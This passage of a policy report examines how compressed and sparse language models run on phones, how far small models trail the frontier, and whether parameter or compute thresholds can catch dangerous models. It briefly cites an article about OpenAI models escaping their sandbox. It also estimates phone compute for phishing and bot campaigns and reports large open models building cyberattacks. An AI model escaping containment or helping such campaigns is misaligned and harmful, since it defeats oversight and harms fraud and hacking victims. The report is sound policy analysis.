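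In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) tested this approach with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The quantized model took up 20.4 GB of storage, but the app's memory use peaked at 2.0 to 2.9 GB. Reading experts from storage slowed generation. A single token can require about 570 MB of them, and the phone generated 512-token replies at about two tokens per second.

A cache keeps recently used experts in memory, but it helps only if it is big enough. When Shams replayed the expert selections from five recorded runs, a 604 MB cache supplied 39% of the experts. A 537 MB cache supplied none, because the software always discarded an expert before the model used it again. A different rule for discarding experts raised the smaller cache's share to 19%, so the cutoff came from the software rather than the phone.

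#### Apple's 20-billion-parameter model

Apple says AFM 3 Core Advanced, its most powerful on-device model, has 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. Flash is too slow for swapping experts at every token, so the model selects a set of experts when it first processes the prompt, keeps them in memory, and reselects only periodically while it writes. A large share of the active parameters are "shared experts" that every request uses, which further reduces copying from flash.

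Apple calls the technique Instruction-Following Pruning. It effectively prunes the model for each request, keeping the removed parts in storage for the next one. The number of active parameters depends on the feature; Apple uses 1 billion for reading text aloud and for dictation.

AFM 3 Core Advanced combines all four methods, since Apple also used quantization-aware training and distillation. Apple's page doesn't give the number of bits per parameter. At 4 bits, the whole model would need 10 GB of storage, and its 4 billion active parameters would need 2 GB of memory. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that the model runs on phones with 12 GB of memory and that some devices get only the 3-billion-parameter model.

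The model's training compute can't be separated neatly from that of the other models in its family. Apple trained one common foundation for all five, including those that run on servers, and then specialised each. The compute used to train the foundation could count in full towards every model or be divided among them.

#### The 400-billion-parameter demonstration

In March 2026, a developer known as anemll ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on an iPhone 17 Pro. The model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. The software developer Willison (2026) reported a speed of 0.6 tokens per second, so a 200-word answer would take more than seven minutes. Wccftech's *iPhone 17 Pro successfully runs 400B LLM locally* notes that even a compressed model of this size normally needs at least 200 GB of memory.

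The phone needed only a small fraction of that because it read experts from flash for each token. Six days earlier, Willison (2026), in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally*, described how Dan Woods had recently done the same on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, where the model produced more than 5.5 tokens per second. Woods drew on a 2023 paper by Apple researchers about running models too big for a device's memory. The model took up 209 GB on disk, or 120 GB in a more heavily quantized form.

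When anemll posted the video to Hacker News as *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM*, one commenter pointed out that each layer uses only 4 or 10 of its 512 experts per token. Even so, 17 billion parameters take up about 5 GB in the smaller of Woods's two versions, and much of that has to be read from storage for every token.

The demonstration shows that the number of parameters no longer firmly limits what a phone can run. Few people would use the model for conversation at that speed, but a phone left plugged in overnight could generate about 17,000 tokens in eight hours if it didn't overheat.

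#### Models with more than two counts

Newer designs make the parameter count even harder to state. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as designed for local deployment. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports about 35 billion main parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, plus about 20.5 billion in lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The model therefore has 3.8, 35 or 55.5 billion parameters, depending on which ones are counted.

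### What each method does to the three measures

A developer who wants a model whose weights take up about 4 GB of a phone's memory could start with a dense 27B model trained on 36 trillion tokens and quantize it to about one bit per parameter. The quantized model would still have 27 billion parameters, and its training compute would still be 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer could instead settle for 4 bits per parameter, which leaves room for 8 billion parameters. If the developer prunes the model to that size, its training compute still includes the original's 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Distilling the model into a new 8-billion-parameter student, also trained on 36 trillion tokens, takes 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if the teacher's compute isn't counted. The two smaller models would have the same number of parameters and take up the same memory, but the pruned one would have more than three times the training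 compute of the distilled one.

A sparse model could also keep 8 billion parameters in memory at 4 bits and the rest in flash. Its total parameter count would then be limited by the phone's storage and by how long the user will wait for a response.

| Method | Parameter count | Training compute | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Unchanged | The original's, plus any further training | Falls in line with the bits per parameter |
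| Distillation | The student's own, lower count | The student's, plus the teacher's share if the rule counts it | Falls with the parameter count |
| Pruning | Lower, but debatable if weights are only set to zero | The original's, plus any repair training | Falls, but by less than the share removed if the software must record positions |
| Sparse model in flash | Two counts, total and active | Follows the active count | Depends on how much the software loads; the rest takes up storage |

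The usual formula gives an odd ranking of the four models above. Because the developers' own token totals may differ, the compute figures in the next table assume 36 trillion training tokens for each model. They also exclude any compute used for a teacher model.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute at 36 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
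| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion | 1–4 billion | 0.2–0.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 billion | 2.3 billion | 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

On this assumption, the 397-billion-parameter model took less compute to train than the 27B one, and would have to be trained on about 98 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All four models exceed the EU's lower figure of 10^23 FLOP. Apple's model would just have met the "tens of billions of parameters" in Biden's revoked order if all its parameters were counted, but would have fallen far short if only its active parameters were.

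### Memory, speed, heat, battery and download size

The memory left over after loading the weights limits how long a text the model can handle. If one-bit Bonsai needs as much working memory as PrismML measured for the ternary version, a phone app with 6 GB of memory could handle about 20,000 tokens, or perhaps 55,000 if it compresses this working memory. It could not handle the model's advertised limit of 262,000 tokens.

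Speed depends largely on how fast the phone can read its memory, since a dense model needs all its weights for every token. Bonsai 27B produces about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max, which requires reading about 43 GB of weights per second. PrismML's smaller one-bit model, with 8 billion parameters, takes up 1.28 GB and reaches 44 tokens per second on an iPhone, according to the company's *Bonsai 8B mlx 1bit*. Eleven tokens per second is faster than most people read, but models like Bonsai often write out long reasoning before they answer, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning would take four and a half minutes at that speed.

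Using fewer bits per weight doesn't always make a model faster, because the chip has to unpack the compressed weights. According to a page of user notes titled *Bonsai 27B*, several people saw no speed gain over an ordinary 4-bit version of the same model, and one iPhone app restricts the 27B model to the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max.

Long use heats the phone. Shams ran a series of short requests on an iPhone and stopped at the twelfth, after about 16 minutes of generation with pauses between requests, because the phone's heat reading had risen above its normal level. The phone hadn't crashed, and the reading alone doesn't prove that it had slowed down. The reading stayed normal during four longer replies of about five minutes each.

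The battery runs down quickly too. One 512-token reply from Shams's sparse model used about 1.9% of the charge, a rate that would empty a full battery in under four hours. For Bonsai, gmagazine cites PrismML's white paper as reporting 672 tokens per 1% of an iPhone's battery. That is more than twice as many tokens per percent as Shams's model, though the two measurements used different methods and are only roughly comparable. At 11 tokens per second, Bonsai would drain a full charge in about an hour and three-quarters of continuous use. These limits matter less for occasional questions than for agents, which may run hundreds of steps without a person present.

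Finally, people have to get the model onto the phone. The repackaged Bonsai from LM Studio Community is a 3.80 GB download, plus 0.93 GB for the part that handles images. At 50 megabits per second, the language model takes about ten minutes to download, Shams's 20.4 GB model takes nearly an hour, and the 120 GB version of the 397-billion-parameter model takes more than five hours. The engineer at Separate Concerns warns that adoption drops sharply when a model is too large to download comfortably, unless the company offering it makes the phone. A phone maker can deliver a model with the operating system. In July 2026, Apple was reportedly in talks with PrismML (Chawake, 2026, *Apple talking to startup that could cram GPT-class AI into iPhone*).

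## How capable phone-sized models are and how far they trail the frontier

The best models that fit on a phone score close to much larger ones on mathematics and short coding exercises. They do worse than larger models on factual recall and on tasks that require a series of actions. In 2025, small models matched scores on two tests of expert knowledge that frontier models had reached about 8 to 17 months earlier. There is much less evidence that a phone-sized model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and most of it is extrapolated from larger models.

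### Smaller models, same scores

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) measured how quickly the model size needed for a given level of performance has shrunk. Puri, who works at the American research organisation RAND, took scores from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged the results on six benchmarks for each of more than 5,000 open-weight models. For each date, he took all the models that had passed a given average and recorded the size at the 25th percentile, meaning that a quarter of them were smaller.

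Puri found that the model size needed for an average benchmark score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the other score levels he tracked, from 30% to 50%, and on each benchmark separately. He consulted his web sources in May 2025, so the year probably ended around then. The best model on the leaderboard averaged only 52%, and the trend covers middling open models rather than the frontier.

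Puri warns that a high benchmark score doesn't make a model useful, because developers can tune models for well-known tests. If they did this more in later years, the real change is smaller than tenfold.

### What a harmful campaign needs

Puri also estimated how much computing power someone would need to run four kinds of harmful campaign with models of up to 30 billion parameters. He modelled each on real events:

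- a 2015 email fraud that cost the networking company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, which he represented as about 10,000 messages to 1,000 employees
- a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum
- DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images from photos of clothed people, represented as about 100,000 images
- phone fraud in which a cloned voice replies to the victim within seconds

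He ran text, image and speech models on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and measured the calculations and memory traffic each task required. He then simulated each campaign many times, varying assumptions such as message length and model size. To allow for anything he had left out, he widened the ranges by a factor of ten at both ends. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would exceed the top of every range.

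One iPhone could write the text for the Twitter campaign, without a V100. At 50 to 100 tokens each, the 65,000 posts come to between 3.3 and 6.5 million tokens. Bonsai 27B, at 11 tokens per second, could generate them in three to seven days if the phone stayed plugged in and didn't slow down from heat. The operator would still have to get the campaign's 13,000 accounts some other way.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters would do these jobs well enough. He cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on political topics than a human control group. In other studies he cites, people spotted fake faces and voices made by small models only about 60% of the time. His evidence on phishing is weaker because it comes from Claude 3.5, a large closed model. He argues that several open models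 with fewer than 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a public ranking based on users' preferences.

#### Ordinary workloads

Puri then considered whether a limit on computing power could stop such campaigns without disrupting legitimate work. He estimated how much computation five ordinary uses of AI require and reported that each needs more computation than any of the campaigns. The last row of the table is a separate estimate, based on the usual two operations per parameter for each token and Puri's ranges for the campaign.

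| Workload | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls in a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for 8 hours | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Recognising objects during 4 hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 10^18 to 10^19 |
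| Writing the Twitter campaign's posts | 10^16 to 6 × 10^17 |

On this estimate, the Twitter campaign needs more computation than the call centre or the phishing filter, so Puri's claim about all five workloads looks too strong. He also miscounted the tokens for the phishing filter. If a thousand employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, the total is 10 million tokens, but he used 800,000.

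His practical conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the Twitter campaign would also stop the protein research and the recommendation engine. All of these figures except the recommendation engine's are for running a finished model, which the size thresholds in European and American law don't count.

### Bonsai compared with its parent

PrismML has published scores for both versions of Bonsai 27B and for the original Qwen model. The figures below are averages over 15 benchmarks in six categories.

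| Category | Original | Ternary (laptop) | One-bit (phone) | Points lost on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 3.6 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 6.8 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 12.6 |
| Knowledge and science | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 | 9.7 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 | 13.0 |
| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 8.9 |

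PrismML ran these tests itself, and it has a product to promote. The independent developer's measurements on the hipfire model page compared next-token predictions, not performance on tasks, so they can't confirm the scores. PrismML also describes tool calling as within a few points of the original, but its table shows that the phone version lost 14 points.

The loss in mathematics is small partly because the tests are easy for the original. The decline looks larger in the error rate, which rose from 4.7% for the original to 8.3% for the phone version.

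For misuse, the uneven losses matter more than the average. Someone who wants a persuasive message or a short script needs only one good answer, and can read each attempt and ask again if it is bad. An agent that breaks into a network has to choose a tool, give it the right input, interpret the result and choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. If each step succeeded as often as the tool-use tasks in PrismML's tests, the original model would complete five steps in a row 33% of the time and the phone version 13%. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can recover from some mistakes, so these percentages only illustrate how a moderate loss accumulates. An attacker with a phone can also retry almost for free, at least until the failed attempts alert the target.

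### Capability per parameter

Puri's tenfold figure is close to an earlier estimate. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's "capability density" as follows:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score. Density is that count divided by the model's actual parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. To calculate effective parameter counts, the researchers trained six very small models and fitted a curve that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. They then fitted a second curve, partly to larger published models, that predicts benchmark scores from the error. They use the two curves in reverse to convert any model's score into an effective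 parameter count.

Across 29 open-weight models, the highest density, meaning capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months, or roughly twelvefold a year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B four months after Mistral's release.

The researchers used five benchmarks and caution that the rate depends on which ones they choose. Extra training also raises a model's density as they define it. They assumed a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 36 trillion counts as dense even if its design is no better. Since developers now train small models on far more data, some of the drop in parameter count comes from longer training, and training compute may have fallen much more slowly.

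Xiao and colleagues also found that pruning and distillation usually produced models with lower density than the originals. Quantization lowers density too, because the score drops while the parameter count stays the same. Bonsai's advantage is in ability per gigabyte, which density doesn't measure but which determines how capable a model can fit on a phone.

#### Facts don't compress like skills

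Small models haven't improved at everything. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) argues that reasoning is a general procedure that better training can fit into fewer parameters, whereas an arbitrary fact, such as the year a club was founded, has to take up space in the model. Earlier research estimated that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, partly with a language model's help, and sorted them into seven levels of obscurity. The share a model answered correctly tracked its parameter count closely across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, models of a given size would have gained about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish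 from zero.

For sparse models, total parameter count predicted knowledge better than active parameter count. A phone that keeps a large sparse model in flash storage could therefore give access to more knowledge than the size of its working memory suggests.

Li's result also gives a reason to expect one-bit models to lose facts. Bonsai's language weights contain about 30 billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model filled to capacity would hold 54 billion bits of facts, so the phone version couldn't store them all. Nobody outside Alibaba knows how close the original was to capacity, but PrismML's own tests show that knowledge and science scores dropped by almost 10 points. A phone can make up for some of this by searching the web or reading stored documents.

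### Three different lags

Estimates of how far small or open models trail the frontier often seem to conflict because they measure different lags. Some measure the time until any open-weight model matches an earlier frontier model, while others cover only models that fit on a gaming computer, or only those that fit on a phone. The phone lag should be the longest, because open models that fit on a phone also fit on a good gaming computer.

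#### Open-weight models of any size

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each leading open-weight model by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

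Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score is 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. This lets researchers compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption is a poor fit for a model like Bonsai, which is good at mathematics and poor at using tools.

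In cybersecurity the lag is somewhat longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October, gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

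None of this means that a phone can match the frontier three months later. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 155 GB even at Bonsai's 1.125 bits each.

#### Consumer graphics cards

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that anyone with a top gaming graphics card, which cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks. The estimate is 16 months old and predates most of the agent abilities that matter for cyberattacks.

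#### Phones

Epoch AI's data for that estimate include several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which would take up 2 to 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Applying Raschka's method to two of them gives a rough estimate of how far phone-sized models lag behind the frontier. The first benchmark in the table, GPQA Diamond, consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions. MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects.

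| Small model | Benchmark | Score | First closed model in the data to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen3 8B), May 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen3 8B), May 2025 | MMLU-Pro | 74% | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 12 months |
| Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 | 11 months |
| Hunyuan 4B, August 2025 | MMLU-Pro | 52% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 17 months |

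The lags are longer on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on broad knowledge, as expected from Li's results. The measured lags are probably shorter than the real ones, because quantizing the models to fit on a phone would lower their scores a little, and Epoch AI's warning about tuning for benchmarks applies here too. Two models and two multiple-choice tests can't establish how far phones trail in general, and the tests don't measure performance on long tasks.

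The densing law gives another, more speculative estimate. If density kept doubling every 3.3 months, a 27-billion-parameter model would match today's 400-billion-parameter models in about 13 months, and a 4-billion-parameter model in about 22. Li's findings suggest that neither would match the larger models on obscure facts.

### Diminishing returns to scale

Some researchers expect the gap between large and small AI projects to close almost entirely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, compares a frontier developer whose training spending grows 3.6-fold every year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI*, 2026).

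Both developers benefit from cheaper chips and better algorithms. In the brief, computing power doubles about every two years, and better algorithms double the value of each operation about every eight months. Together, these would give the meek developer about four times as much effective compute each year for the same money. The frontier developer gets the same boost on top of its growing budget, so its lead in compute keeps widening.

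But a model's prediction error falls more and more slowly as compute rises, and can't fall below a certain floor. The gap in error between the two models can't exceed the meek model's distance from that floor, and that distance shrinks every year. In the researchers' calculations, the gap widens and then closes.

The argument concerns error in predicting text, and a small difference in that error could still matter a great deal. The researchers acknowledge this for contests between adversaries, where a slightly stronger player can keep winning. Cybersecurity is such a contest between attackers and defenders. The researchers also doubt that the model holds if developers train on synthetic data or find new methods that teach skills people don't have.

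A phone also imposes a different constraint from a small training budget, because even a model that Apple or Google spends heavily to train has to fit in a few gigabytes. The meek-models argument also assumes that chips keep getting cheaper, but phone memory has become more expensive. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of using AI has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for a given benchmark score, but that includes savings in data centres that a phone can't share.

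### Cyber and biological capabilities

#### What researchers have measured

The clearest evidence of dangerous abilities in open-weight models comes from large ones. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working cyberattacks by itself. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced its first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

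In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by more on a long simulated cyberattack than on short tasks. On the 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The long test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and no active defenders, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of what they were doing during a long task.

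Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A phone running Bonsai would need about 105 days to generate that many. An agent reads many of its tokens, which is faster than generating them, but on a phone it would also have a much shorter memory of what it had already tried.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biological and cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 is too big for a 32 GB graphics card, let alone a phone, so the result doesn't show how far phone-sized models trail the closed models.

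#### What can be extrapolated

If small models trailed in hacking by the same 8 to 17 months as on the two multiple-choice tests, a phone-sized model would match Mythos Preview between December 2026 and September 2027. It will probably take longer, because tool use is among the abilities that compression weakened most in Bonsai, and multiple-choice scores are a poor guide to whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack.

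A forecast by Ahmad Osman, published in AI Engineer's (2026) write-up of his talk, points to a later date. He expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on one 32 GB gaming card by late 2027, and calls this conservative. Shrinking such a model another fivefold, to fit a phone app's 6 GB, would take about eight months at the densing law's rate. Phones would then run it in mid-2028, though it would be weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview. This estimate combines one practitioner's guess with a trend that Xiao and colleagues measured on general benchmarks, so it could easily be wrong by a year in either direction.

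Less ambitious cyberattacks require less ability. Phishing messages, and perhaps simple malicious scripts, depend on writing prose and short pieces of code, which Bonsai does nearly as well as its parent model. As Puri modelled it, the Ubiquiti fraud required only convincing emails from accounts the attackers already controlled.

Biological weapons are harder to judge. Making one requires specialised facts as well as general reasoning, and Li's results suggest that a small model will lack many obscure facts however well its developer trains it. But Li's questions covered founding dates and researchers' careers, not laboratory methods. A user could also load papers and manuals onto the phone and have the model explain them. The model's reasoning would then matter more than its memory, and small models have been improving fastest at reasoning.

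## Does the argument against size thresholds hold?

Capable phone-sized models give critics of size thresholds an argument with four premises:

1. A size trigger is justified only if size tracks a model's capacity for severe harm.
2. Compression and better training bring that capacity below any workable cutoff.
3. Models that run offline escape the controls that hosted models have.
4. Lowering the cutoff to catch them would sweep in masses of harmless models.

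If all four are true, size can't be the main trigger for oversight. A trigger is the fact that brings a model or its developer under a rule.

California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument before anyone ran a 27B model on a phone. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, in which he warned that a law focused on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

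### Does size have to track danger?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes the fullest case for the first premise. The Canadian AI company based this policy primer on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led its research lab at the time. Cohere points out that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation, for example for babies' birth weight or for aircraft flying near obstacles, because what they measure has a direct and well-documented link to harm. Training compute is linked to harm only indirectly, through what a model can do. Better data, later tuning and new architectures change what a model can do for the same compute, and its risk also depends on where people use it and how well its developer has made it safe.

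Heim and Koessler accept that both links are loose, but they argue that a threshold doesn't have to measure risk. They think it should serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, showing regulators which models might be dangerous and making the companies that build them spend money on finding out whether they are. A regulator could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, as long as the regulator can lift them if they turn out to be unnecessary. Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay overlooks this limited role.

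Cohere's own medical example fits their view well. Many babies with low birth weight are healthy, but doctors still use the cutoff to decide which babies to watch more closely.

Heim and Koessler also give a reason unrelated to danger for using compute thresholds. Training compute is proportional to what the developer spent on computing, so the threshold puts the burden on companies that can afford it. The "only if" in the first premise is therefore too strong.

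Still, this defence covers only the harmless models that a threshold catches, not the dangerous ones it misses. The developer of a harmless model has to notify the authorities and run some tests, and in the EU it can contest the classification. But if a threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody examines it further. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and they leave those partly to other laws. Dangerous phone-sized models would be among those missed. A more defensible first premise is that a size threshold works as a filter only if few dangerous models fall below it, or if some other rule catches the ones that do.

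### How parameter thresholds fail

Cohere's best examples are about parameter counts. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse on a public leaderboard than Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. Cohere's own Aya 23, also with 8 billion, beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. A threshold of 20 billion parameters, one reading of "tens of billions" in Biden's revoked order, would have covered only the weaker model in each pair.

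These examples are less relevant to compute thresholds. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An 8B model would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Both models in the Falcon comparison are therefore below that threshold, which would have treated them alike.

Puri found that the model size needed for a given score fell roughly tenfold in a year, which undermines any fixed parameter threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a capable 4B model would also catch BLOOM, Falcon and every other weak model with more than 4 billion parameters. Quantization doesn't undermine the threshold, because it leaves the parameter count unchanged, and Bonsai still has all 27 billion of its parameters.

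Parameter counts are also ambiguous for sparse models, which can be counted in several ways, and a developer would naturally prefer the lowest count. The second premise therefore holds against parameter thresholds.

### How compute thresholds fail

A compute threshold works better than a size threshold when models are compressed. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "material modifications", according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. A company that compressed its own 10^26-operation model to fit on a phone would therefore still have a frontier model under California law, because the original training run still counts.

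In distillation, the student model has its own training run, and nothing on that list clearly includes the computing its teacher does. The EU's count is broader. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Heim and Koessler quote, includes "synthetic data generation", so the computing a teacher uses to generate its student's training text should count. The recital doesn't mention the computing used to train the teacher.

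#### When ability stops following compute

Better training is a more serious threat to compute thresholds than compression is. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that nearly every major AI rule assumes that developers make models more capable mainly by scaling up pre-training. While that was true, regulators had an easy job because only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, their purchases of chips and energy were visible, and researchers could roughly forecast how good a model would be. If developers find other ways to improve models, more companies will reach the frontier, and regulators will no longer be able to identify them by how much compute they use.

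Caputo also expects the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to become the cutoff in practice. The act lets the Commission designate models below it, but the Commission can't evaluate every general-purpose model.

Part of Caputo's case is out of date. In early 2025 he cited reports that pre-training was reaching its limits, partly because good training text was scarce. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the research organisation METR estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss (a model's error in predicting text before any later training) has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But METR found no matching acceleration in what the models can do, and nobody has settled why. Pre-training has kept improving, but its link to ability has weakened, which is what matters for Caputo's argument.

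Anthropic's figures show the same thing within one family of models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training loss than o3, a model trained to reason at length, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Comparisons between the two companies' models are rough, because the companies measure loss on different text and Anthropic ran its tests with different settings.

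Counting the later training helps less than one might expect. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually about 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A little extra compute could therefore make a model much more capable while barely raising the total that a threshold measures. Developers now use much more compute in this phase, so the total captures more of it than it used to, but Epoch AI finds that rules often leave out distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning.

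Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because the research linking compute to performance had measured pre-training. They also wrote that regulators should add other measures to the extent that this link weakens. Their disagreement with Caputo is therefore largely about how much it has already weakened, and the evidence since 2024 favours Caputo.

#### Which harms

None of this proves that a phone-sized model can cause severe harm. The first premise is about severe harm, but the best evidence on small models concerns fraud, fake images and political spam. State laws on frontier models target catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The largest loss among the cases Puri modelled was the $46 million email fraud, less than a twentieth of that sum. If phones make such frauds easier, that is a good reason to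 police fraud, but the size thresholds were not meant to prevent it.

For catastrophic harm, the second premise is a forecast. Rough estimates for hacking point to 2027 or 2028, and there is no good estimate for biological weapons.

### The first model to reach a capability

Defenders of compute thresholds also reply that a threshold is meant to catch the first model with a dangerous ability. That model is usually large and expensive, and a phone version comes later.

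The trend in costs supports the argument against size thresholds. CNAS, an American security think tank, calculates that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. The rates that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used in their work on small AI projects give a similar figure. If better algorithms double the value of each operation every eight months, they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 180 in five years. Cheaper chips account for the remaining factor of about six, but they don't change the number of operations needed.

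At that rate, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP after about two years and nine months. That is the compute needed to train a 27B model on 36 trillion tokens. A regulator who tested the first model would have that long to warn hospitals, get software fixed or decide what to do about open weights. The delay could be shorter, as the lags of 8 to 17 months on multiple-choice tests suggest, or longer for abilities that depend on obscure facts.

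Many phone-sized models are also made from large ones. Apple distilled its phone models from a larger model, and testing that model would give some idea of what the smaller ones might do. Bonsai is a harder case for defenders of size thresholds, because its parent has just as many parameters and, if it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, would itself be below the EU's threshold.

### Claude models below the American threshold

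The first-model defence assumes that the first models are above the threshold. Some of the Claude models that Kaplan put below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier, which casts doubt on that assumption. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement that many of these models used "considerably less". The post also links to a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first phase.

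Anthropic needed fewer operations than outsiders had assumed. Compression was not the reason, because these are large models that run in data centres.

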